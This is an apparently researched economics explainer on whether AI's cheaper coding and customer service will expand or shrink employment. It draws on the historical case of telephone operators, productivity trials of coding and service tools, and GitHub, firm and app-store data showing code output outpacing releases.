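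Oks expects AI to follow the same sequence. He thinks it will displace few workers while firms fit it into jobs designed for people, and that the main threat to jobs will come from firms that reorganise their work around AI. In customer service, the equivalent of the banking app would be a product that prevents problems or fixes them unasked, so that customers don't need to contact the company.

### Telephone operators

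The closest precedent for call-centre staff is the telephone operator. Operators were entry-level workers who handled one short request after another, and up to 40 per cent of them left each year. In 1920 about 2 per cent of working women in the United States were operators, and AT&T, which ran most of the telephone network, was the country's largest employer.

Telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The number of possible connections grew much faster than the number of subscribers, so AT&T needed ever more operators and its costs rose. Around 1919 it began to introduce dial telephones and mechanical switches, which let callers make local connections themselves, but converting the whole network took until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* argues that conversion took so long because AT&T first had to adapt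 its other activities, nearly all of which had developed around the operators.

Dialled local calls needed no operator, so lower prices created no extra work connecting them, however much demand rose. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, counted operators in the complete US census records from 1910 to 1940.

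| Telephone operators in the United States | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At telephone companies | 73,030 | 134,630 | 182,040 | 152,700 |
| At other employers' switchboards | 2,400 | 5,740 | 22,830 | 41,170 |
| All operators | 75,430 | 140,370 | 204,870 | 193,870 |
| Young women at telephone companies | 52,400 | 92,200 | 107,800 | 42,500 |

The last row covers operators who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mainly recruited and for whom operating was a common first job. Their number fell by 61 per cent in the 1930s, as the share of AT&T's telephones with a dial rose from 32 to 60 per cent. The total number of operators fell by only 5 per cent, partly because hotels, hospitals and large firms were hiring operators for their own switchboards. The work that remained at telephone companies was harder and went to older, more experienced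 women.

The Great Depression also affected those national figures, so Feigenbaum and Gross used difference-in-differences to compare cities that had switched to dial with cities that had not. Their sample had 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched by 1940. The timing was partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent almost immediately.

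The researchers then followed individual operators for ten years, using family trees compiled online by descendants to trace women who changed their names at marriage. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood. Operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to be operators a decade later. Those over 25 fared worst, and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators of all ages who still worked were about 10 points more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation.

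Women who reached working age after the switch did much better. About 3 per cent of young working women had been operators, and the switch cut that share by 1.5 percentage points. Waitressing gained 0.8 points, typing and secretarial work 0.5 and beauty work 0.1. These gains offset nearly all of the loss, and the employment rate of young women did not fall. Their occupations paid about 1 per cent less on average.

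Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, so Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression. The new work was not a Jevons effect on jobs, because it was in other occupations and did not come from cheaper telephone calls.

Telephone operators are an imperfect comparison for call-centre staff, because one company employed most operators and spread the change over decades, while thousands of companies can adopt AI for customer service at the same time. The change within each city was also more abrupt than most automation today, since the city lost its local operators within minutes of the switch. The comparison fits best where AI resolves an enquiry without staff.

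### Bookkeepers, programmers and their neighbours

Cheaper work can also add jobs in one occupation while removing them from a related one. Angelo (2026) writes in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* that accounting software "gutted" bookkeeping jobs while the wider accounting industry grew, and that the growth went to a smaller number of highly qualified accountants. Angelo was responding to a prediction by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, that AI will enlarge professions such as law and consulting. Angelo gives no employment figures, so the example is weaker evidence than the censuses of tellers and operators.

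Suppose a firm employs 60 bookkeepers and 40 accountants. Software cuts the bookkeeping in each set of accounts by 80 per cent and leaves the accountants' part unchanged, and the lower price doubles the firm's sales. The firm then needs 24 bookkeepers and 80 accountants. Total employment rises from 100 to 104, but three in five bookkeepers lose their jobs. Demand for the firm's accounts rises equally for both occupations, but the software does most of the bookkeepers' work and none of the accountants'.

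One occupation does not always grow at a neighbouring one's expense. Bessen notes that the number of paralegals rose as the market for software that searches documents for evidence boomed, although law firms' use of that software had given paralegals reason to expect the same decline as bookkeepers.

The job title "computer programmer" has been declining for decades, Bessen writes, although the number of software developers reached a record in early 2026. In US job statistics, programmers mainly write code to others' specifications, while developers also design the software. By these definitions, earlier tools reduced the work of building software, and the jobs that grew were those that included deciding what to build, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

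Relabelling may account for part of the change. An employer who renames a programmer a developer moves one job from the shrinking category to the growing one without changing anyone's work. The fair test of a Jevons effect on jobs is therefore the combined employment of the two titles. That total would still not show what happened to people who could write code but not design a system, and coding agents now compete most directly with the skill of writing code.

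### Which phase software and customer service are in

Bessen also followed all 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation. Outright extinction therefore looks rare, but the count misses other job losses. An occupation can survive after losing nearly half its workers, as tellers did, and Bessen classes telegraph operators separately because their technology became obsolete, although their jobs disappeared too.

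These cases do not show where software or customer service falls on the curve that cloth followed. Bessen estimated the elasticities for cloth, steel and cars from records covering the whole rise and fall in employment, but a forecaster in 1850 would have had only the rise. He also warns that demand may follow a different pattern in the markets AI serves. New kinds of software could renew demand in a way that a lower price for the same cloth could not.

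How fast AI lowers prices adds to the uncertainty. In 2019 Bessen expected elasticities to fall only modestly over ten or twenty years if AI served the same markets as earlier computing. But in his model, elasticity depends on price, not time. Output per worker in cotton grew by about 3 per cent a year for most of the nineteenth century, doubling roughly every 23 years. If AI made software or customer service cheaper several times faster than that, each industry would pass through the same phases of demand in fewer years.

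Rising employment is a poor guide to when an occupation will start to shrink. The number of bank tellers was near its peak in 2007, when Apple introduced the iPhone. By 2015, when Bessen's book *Learning by Doing* made tellers the standard example of a job that survived automation, their numbers had been falling for about five years.

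## Trials of AI tools with programmers and service agents

Demand can respond to cheaper work only if AI saves human time. The best way to measure that saving is a randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random who may use a tool, or on which tasks, and compare the results. Companies and academics have run large trials with both programmers and service agents. Most of these trials tested tools that firms have since replaced, and AI has improved so much that the results are now partly out of date.

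### Code completion, 2022 to 2024

The largest trials of a coding assistant tested an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed experiments that three companies ran in 2022 and 2023. Microsoft offered Copilot to about half of 1,746 developers, and the consulting firm Accenture offered it to 61 per cent of 320 developers in Southeast Asia. An unnamed electronics manufacturer invited all 3,054 of its developers, but chose at random which teams got it first.

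Many developers ignored the offer of an AI tool. At Microsoft, 8.5 per cent of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and two more emails five months later brought the share to 42.5 per cent. At Microsoft and Accenture, developers with an offer completed about 5 per cent more pull requests than those without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But that figure averages users with people who never tried the tool. If an offer raises a group's output by 5 per cent and a quarter of the group accepts, the users must have gained about 20 per cent, assuming the offer had no effect on everyone else.

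Using a more refined version of this calculation, Cui and colleagues estimate that Copilot users completed 26 per cent more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 per cent. The estimated increase was 27 per cent at Microsoft, 18 per cent at Accenture and 54 per cent at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier experiment after layoffs affected 42 per cent of the participants. Pull requests appeared to fall in that experiment, though the data were very noisy, and including it lowers the combined estimate to 21 per cent.

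A pull request is a convenient unit of work, but developers decide how big to make one. Cui and colleagues argue that each company's habits keep the size fairly stable. An assistant could change those habits, for instance by making it easy to split one piece of work into several pull requests. The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of pull requests from Copilot users, while at Accenture the success rate for compiling code fell by 17 per cent.

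If pull requests stayed the same size and developers worked the same hours, completing 26 per cent more of them means spending 21 per cent less time on each. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) timed 96 Google engineers on one complex task. Those with the company's AI tools of summer 2024 also took about 21 per cent less time, though the confidence interval was wide. In an earlier laboratory trial, AI cut the time by more than half, but participants wrote a very basic web server, a task that probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

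At Microsoft, developers below the median job grade increased their output by 21 to 40 per cent, depending on the measure, and those above it by 7 to 16 per cent. The samples were too small to rule out chance as the reason for the gap.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that did not depend on counting pull requests (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each before a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one, so access to AI could not affect how they defined the tasks. When AI was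 allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Outside experts in economics predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and those in machine learning predicted 38 per cent.

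Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or unclear evidence for the rest. They warn that many of the likely causes are specific to this setting, where people knew their code very well and the projects had strict standards. Their result is compatible with the Copilot trials, which covered a much wider range of developers and also found the smallest gains among senior ones. It means that developers' own reports of how much time they save are unreliable.

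METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18 per cent and the new recruits' by 4 per cent. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out zero effect.

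| Study | Tools | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues (converted from pull requests) | Copilot, 2022–23 | 21 per cent less | 6 to 32 per cent less |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's internal tools, 2024 | 21 per cent less | wide |
| Becker and colleagues | Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | 19 per cent more | 2 to 39 per cent more |
| METR, returning developers | Agents and assistants, from August 2025 | 18 per cent less | 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more |
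| METR, new recruits | Agents and assistants, from August 2025 | 4 per cent less | 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more |

METR regards the newer data as unreliable, largely because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed the tasks where AI would help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove more people away. Developers who ran several agents at once could not easily say how long a task took, because they did other work while they waited.

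METR concludes that the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much larger. It is considering shorter, more intensive trials, higher pay, and tasks that the researchers choose. Another option is to assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop developers from holding back tasks, but it might put off even more of those who value AI most.

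Surveys avoid the recruitment problem, but they again rely on people to judge their own productivity. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants' median estimate of their speed-up was threefold, but they thought the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. Value matters more for the argument about jobs, because people may spend the time they save on tasks that were hardly worth doing. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed.

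Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature on coding assistants, of which a typical study used five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that no simple figure applies everywhere. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. Engineers who understand a program less well may later take longer to repair or extend it.

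### What agents now finish alone

Coding agents have improved faster than researchers can organise trials of them. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring the training of new models and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished ones.

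These numbers come without a control group, and OpenAI sells the agents. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better choices of task could explain part of the rise. Still, the AI tools in the 2022 and 2023 trials could only suggest lines of code, and no agent of that period could have done half a day's research work on its own.

The time an AI agent saves depends on how often it succeeds and on how long people spend handing over tasks and checking the results. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and handing it over and checking the result takes 30 minutes. If people redo every failed task from scratch, a success rate of 23 per cent saves 6 per cent of their time. Doubling the success rate to 46 per cent raises the saving almost fivefold, to 29 per cent. But if handing over and checking took 83 minutes, people would save nothing even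 at the higher rate.

In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents had completed in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. Researchers interviewed for the company's November report still complained of poor judgement and "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development in which its model Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, though the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

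The agents are expensive, so the saving in human time overstates the saving in cost. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays less than that to run its own models. An outside company paying list price for the same usage would need a very large gain in output before its software became any cheaper.

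### Suggested replies for service agents

The best-known evidence from customer service comes from one early AI tool. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 human agents who answered typed questions for a company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines. The tool ran on GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, and was trained further on the company's chats, with extra weight given to those of its best agents. It suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore.

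The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because only two people were available to run the training sessions. The researchers could therefore use difference-in-differences, comparing agents who had the tool with colleagues who did not yet have it. Agents resolved 1.97 issues an hour before they had the tool. It added 0.30, a gain of 15 per cent, while customer satisfaction did not change. A cruder comparison that ignores differences between individuals gives 24 per cent, because managers tended to give the tool to people who were already faster.

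Managers chose which workers got the tool, so the main result is not based on random assignment. A small randomised pilot that the company ran with about 50 workers in August 2020 suggests similar gains. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not know which workers were in the control group, so they had to compare the pilot's users with everyone else.

The gain might be smaller on the telephone. The average chat became 8.5 per cent shorter, which alone would raise output by only about 9 per cent. Much of the rest of the gain came from agents handling more chats at once, which they cannot do with phone calls.

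Beginners gained the most from the tool. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour, while those with over a year's experience resolved no more than before. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent, and the most skilled kept roughly the same pace but gave slightly worse service. An agent with two months' experience and the tool did as well as one with more than six months' experience without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passed the best agents' methods on to everyone else. Agents kept some of that knowledge. When the tool broke down, those who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. If beginners become useful sooner, they should be more attractive to employers, so it is unclear why some firms using AI have hired fewer of them.

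Later experiments suggest that faster replies are not always better. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a year-long randomised experiment with 138 agents and over 250,000 conversations. AI improved service in some circumstances and backfired in others.

### When the AI talks to the customer

More recent trials test AI systems that answer customers directly, so they are more relevant to the automated share. Workers spend time on these contacts only to supervise the AI and take over when it fails. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment that the Chinese company Alibaba ran in its online shopping service in August 2024, with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Workers in the treated group supervised an AI agent on the chats that Alibaba judged suitable for it, stepped in where necessary and handled the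 other chats themselves. Workers in the control group handled every chat. Alibaba paid workers the same way for a suitable chat whether they or the AI handled it, so they had no financial reason to take over.

The Tuck School of Business at Dartmouth, where one of the researchers teaches, titled its article on the findings *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. The 2024 AI agent is of the same generation as that year's coding tools, so its failures are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

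A company could gain from replacing staff with a cheaper AI system even if its service became slightly worse. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) compares an AI sales agent called Javo with 59 human sales staff on 20 websites for hotels, holiday homes, furniture and beauty products. Visitors knew when they were talking to an AI, and the AI's cost included human monitoring. The researchers decided in advance that Javo would pass if it turned at most a tenth fewer conversations into sales than people did, reasoning that a business would accept some lost sales in exchange for a much lower cost.

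### What a trial holds fixed

These trials measure how much human time AI saves on a given amount of work, but not how much more work customers want once it is cheaper. If the number of contacts stayed the same, the 15 per cent gain from suggested replies would let 87 agents do the work of 100, and the study cannot show whether contacts would grow enough to occupy the other 13. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that they could not observe wages or the company's demand for labour, and that firms might hire more beginners now that beginners are more productive, or might build AI that replaces them.

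The trials were also too short for companies to change their prices or staffing in response. Microsoft ended its experiment early because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) covers an earlier four-week trial at Alibaba, which gave a writing assistant to some of 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience. The day after the trial ended, Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents.

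A longer trial of the same kind would still not detect a change in demand, because both groups work for the same company. If cheaper software brought in new projects, or shorter queues brought in more callers, the extra work would reach people with and without the tool, so comparing the two groups would not reveal it. Researchers have to compare whole companies or markets instead.

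## Whether more code has become more software in use

Several research teams have used records from public code projects, app stores and hundreds of companies to study whether cheaper code leads to more software that people use. Most find that AI greatly increases the amount of code, but that the gain shrinks as the code moves through review and release to users.

### How much code agents write

Researchers can count some of the work agents do because it leaves traces in public projects on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that more than 5 per cent of all public commits carried the signature of a single agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, by early 2026, about a year after its launch. The true share of AI-written code is higher, because developers use other agents too and often commit an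 agent's work under their own names. In the same data, GitHub's own agent had opened 694,407 pull requests on behalf of 109,746 people. *Agentic Much?* (2026), an earlier study of agents on GitHub, reports that AI already accounted for a very high proportion of commits in a small share of projects.

The growth is faster inside AI companies. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, up from 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. (To merge code is to accept it into the main version of a program.) Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate how much more research the extra code represents. He gives the result as his own opinion and notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

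Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so producing eight times as much code raises total output by less than eight times. Kwa's simplest formula is U = M^β, where M is the factor by which code grew, β is the share of working time spent coding before AI, and U is the factor by which the researcher's total output grew. If coding took half the time and AI did not help with the other half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

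That formula assumes code is a moderately good substitute for other work, but the answer hardly changes if the assumption is wrong. If code is a poor substitute for thinking and planning, researchers would move most of their time out of coding, leaving 17 per cent for it in one of Kwa's cases. They would then need to write code 23 times faster to produce eight times as much, and total output would rise 2.75 times. If code is a good substitute, they would spend 83 per cent of their time on it and need to write only 4.8 times faster, and total output would rise 2.91 times.

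Kwa's larger worry is that a line of code in 2026 is worth less than a line in 2023. AI tends to write more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is longer by a factor in the middle of that range, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and researchers' output has only about doubled. People also ask agents for things they would never have bothered to write by hand. At METR these included a chart of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and a full rerun of a project's statistics by another method as a single sanity check.

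Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace of progress is consistent with this, because progress also depends on computing power, which coding agents do not supply. The estimate assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but Kwa suspects that some write extra code with AI because they enjoy it. On his estimate, demand would have to grow two and a half times to keep the same number of people busy, rather than the eightfold growth that lines of code would suggest.

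### From lines to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed the code further, using the activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers and Microsoft's internal records of who used Copilot. They distinguished code completion, agents that work while a developer watches and approves, and agents that work alone and submit a finished pull request.

The researchers used a matched event study, a form of difference-in-differences. They paired each developer who took up a tool with a non-user who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and who opened a pull request on the matching date. They took the non-user's activity from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI in private. They then compared each pair from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after. The table gives the percentage gains in weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst of experimenting.

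| Weekly output | Code completion | Agents alongside a developer | Agents working alone | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 | about 1,630 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | about 180 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | about 150 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | about 50 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not estimated | about 30 |

Developers with all three kinds of tool would write 17 times as many lines of code and issue 1.3 times as many releases. The last column adds up gains that Demirer and colleagues estimated for different groups of developers, some in 2022 and others in 2025, so no single group has shown all the gains. Agents that work alone cannot issue releases, and the 30 per cent increase in releases leaves out any indirect help they gave.

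Each figure also averages individual developers' percentage gains, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 20 to 40. Agents working alongside a developer raised commits by 217 per cent in the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent in the most active quarter, who made about 20 commits a week. Weighting the four quarters by how much they commit lowers the average gain from 109 to roughly 70 per cent, which better reflects how much more work the whole group produced.

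People may take up a new tool just as they start a busy spell, which would make any tool look effective. To gauge this bias, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to two products without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro showed no lasting gain in commits, while those who adopted Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine, showed a gain of 23 per cent. Docker may make people more productive, so the bias is probably smaller than 23 per cent. The effect of Claude Code also rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025, as one would expect if the tool was causing the gains.

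The evidence on releases is the weakest part of the study. A percentage gain can't be calculated from zero, so the researchers had to exclude most developers, who had issued no release in the 11 weeks before adoption. Releases rose 29 per cent among Claude Code users, about 1 per cent among users of Copilot's agent and not at all among Codex users.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave no figure for the elasticity of substitution between engineers and AI. Demirer and colleagues estimated it at 0.25 from the step-by-step shrinkage. At that value, engineers and AI have to work in nearly fixed proportions, so more AI is of little use without more engineers.

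They derived the figure from code completion, which speeds up only the writing. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort that stays the same. If output at one stage grows by a factor A, output at the next grows by

(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where 0.75 is the weight of the earlier stage's output and the power of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Code completion multiplied lines by 3.28, so the formula predicts 55 per cent more changed files, and the researchers measured 51 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of changed files by only 59 per cent. Applying the formula four more times, to reach releases, leaves a gain of between 9 and 10 per cent. Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20 per cent, about twice that ceiling, so they must help with later stages as well as with writing. Demirer and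 colleagues draw the same conclusion and expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as agents take on more of the process.

For simplicity, the model does not let developers move the hours they save on writing into reviewing, though in practice they do. Kwa's calculation allows for this and points to an elasticity of at least 0.5. He works out that at 0.3, Anthropic's staff would spend 3.5 per cent of their time on code and write it more than 100 times faster than before, which he finds implausible. Padded code could explain part of the disagreement, since a smaller real increase in code would fit a lower elasticity. The two estimates also cover different people and tools four years apart, and 0.25 describes the code-suggestion tools of 2022 better than the agents of late 2026.

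### Review inside companies

Public projects include many hobbyists, while companies have managers, deadlines and customers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies companies using data from Jellyfish, which sells software that managers use to track their engineers' work. The August 2026 version covers 300 million work events, including code changes, tasks and calendar entries, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

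Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, comparing firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that had not yet. This works if the two groups would otherwise have developed alike. They argue that the date of adoption depends largely on how long legal and security approval takes, which has little to do with a firm's growth. But a firm that expected a busy year might have hurried the approval. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of Copilot and hiring, avoids that problem by using review dates that firms had set before Copilot existed.

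Coding assistants had small effects. Agents raised lines of code by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent. Chen and Stratton then counted finished work in Jira, where teams list tasks and close each one when its code is live. The number of closed tasks rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the estimate ruled out a rise of more than 12 per cent. To check whether tasks had grown bigger, the researchers trained a model to predict how long each would take an engineer. The predicted length did not change.

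Chen and Stratton revised these numbers on 14 November, using data up to August 2026 from 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) summarises the revision in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | up 30 per cent | up 44 per cent |
| Pull requests | up 23 per cent | up 36 per cent |
| Finished tasks | no clear rise, at most 12 per cent | up 14 per cent, borderline significance |

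The new estimate for finished tasks is above the old upper limit. An even earlier draft, which covered about 500 companies when Jellyfish described it, had found no significant rise in features shipped. Better agents, longer experience with them and a changed set of firms could each have contributed to the higher estimate. In the November figures, the gain in finished tasks is still a little under 40 per cent of the gain in pull requests.

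Much of the gain from writing more code is lost in code review. In the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to approval rose by 56 per cent. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, and reviewers took longer and left 39 per cent more comments. In the August version, a larger share of changes also had to go back for revision. Nearly four in five firms had adopted AI tools for reviewing, but people still did most of the reviewing. Hiring more reviewers would help only slowly, because they would have to learn the code first. In 83 per cent of cases, the reviewer already knew it.

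Chen and Stratton estimate that the work of writing code fell by 23 per cent and the work of reviewing it rose by 43 per cent. Whether total hours on the two activities rose or fell depends on how engineers divided their time beforehand. The changes cancel out at a firm that used to spend 1.9 hours writing for every hour of reviewing, and total hours fell where writing took a larger share.

The researchers also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises 58 per cent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding has, output rises 341 per cent. Optimists hope for the second case, but the growth would come from removing much of the work reviewers now do, so output would have to grow a great deal for engineers to benefit.

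Companies can also shorten the queue by checking less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a large company that ordered its developers to double their output. The gain came ten months after the order, and the study attributes it to developers' growing use of AI, not to the order. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and by about half with accumulated use, but hardly at all in older programs. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automatic review soon covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. In Chen and Stratton's data, by contrast, review was slower and more thorough. Woodruff had written that most teams end up rubber-stamping AI's code. He withdrew the claim after reading their paper, but he suspects that firms that pay to monitor their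 engineers are more disciplined than most.

Where code review has become laxer, AI agents may not be the cause. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers in public projects that adopted agents with 228 in projects that did not. Reviews became quicker, less detailed and more permissive in both groups.

Hasty approval could raise the count of finished work now and create more work later. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), a study of 441 public projects, estimates that agents increased commits by 28 to 38 per cent. Among projects that started out with agents, the code also became harder to follow, with a standard measure of complexity rising 27 per cent where teams had written instructions for the AI and 53 per cent where they had not, though more careful teams may have been more likely to write instructions. Someone will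 eventually have to repair or extend that code. Firms in Chen and Stratton's study saw no significant change in bug reports per developer, but bug reports would not show a slow build-up of complexity.

Other parts of the process can also hold up code. The technology publisher O'Reilly cites CircleCI data on 28 million automated build and test runs. Developers were very active on separate working copies of their programs, but the flow of changes into the main versions was flat or falling. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but that checking, review and security now do.

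Chen and Stratton detected no effect on employment either. In the August version, they counted each firm's total staff from LinkedIn and its engineers from active Jellyfish accounts. For AI agents, the estimates rule out falls of more than 2.9 per cent in total staff and 13.8 per cent in engineers.

The limit on total staff is tight, but a substantial loss of engineering jobs could still fit within it. At a firm where one employee in five is an engineer, losing 13.8 per cent of the engineers would cut total staff by 2.8 per cent, which is within the limit. The result is also weak evidence about demand, because companies rarely change their staffing in the first months after buying a tool, and a team that stays the same size while its tools improve will finish more work whether or not customers wanted more. If finished tasks rose 14 per cent and staff did not change, each task took about 12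 per cent less labour. The number of engineers could later rise or fall, depending on whether firms find enough further work.

### More apps and the same amount of use

App stores record both how much new software appears and how many people take it up. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four stores from 2020 to May 2026. They added up the ratings (on Apple's store) or downloads (on Google's stores for Android phones and the Chrome browser) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. They excluded apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled.

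| Store | New apps a month, earlier | New apps a month, latest | New apps with almost no audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 (April 2026) | from 79 to 86 per cent |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 (mid-2026) | slight rise |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 (mid-2026) | from 18 to 31 per cent |

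"Almost no audience" means fewer than 10 ratings on Apple's store, 100 downloads or fewer on Google Play, and fewer than 10 downloads on the Chrome store. Because these thresholds differ, the stores' percentages are not comparable with each other. On SourceForge, the fourth marketplace and an older site for desktop programs, the number of new programs hardly changed.

Agents cannot explain all of the growth. The number of new Chrome extensions began to climb in 2024, before agents were widely available, perhaps because code completion is enough to build something so small. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling since 2020, when it was above 120,000 a month, so the recent rise is a partial recovery.

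Total use of new apps did not rise with their number. On Apple's store and Google Play, each month's new apps together collected about as many ratings and downloads in 2025 as in 2024. On the Chrome store the totals fell, continuing an earlier decline. Because more apps shared this use, the average new app had a smaller audience.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought consumers little. A new blockbuster, or thousands of small successes, would have raised total use, which did not rise. They also reject the possibility that users switched to apps that suited them better without using apps more overall, because the share of apps that fail to reach even a small audience has risen. This last argument is weaker than the others. On Apple's store the share that found an audience fell from 21 to 14 per cent, but if the number of new apps doubled over the same period, the number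 that found an audience grew by about a third. Some people may well have found an app that suited them better.

Usage may be flat because the extra apps are poor. AI makes it easy to produce an app that a store will accept, but people still have to spend time testing it, polishing it and adapting it to what users want. Alternatively, the apps may be as good as ever but hard to find, since search rankings, recommendations and word of mouth do not expand with the number of apps. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Adoption also takes time, and the study covers little more than a year of agent use.

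The two readings have different consequences for engineers. If the apps are poor because the human work is missing, a company that wants a successful app still needs people to do that work, and better tools for testing and polishing could still bring in more users. If users' attention is the limit, lower production costs do little to raise demand for consumer apps, and cheaper development would eventually mean fewer engineers in that part of the industry. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this, and made consumer apps an exception to their claim that demand for software is elastic. Many apps were also free before AI, so cheaper development could not lower their price.

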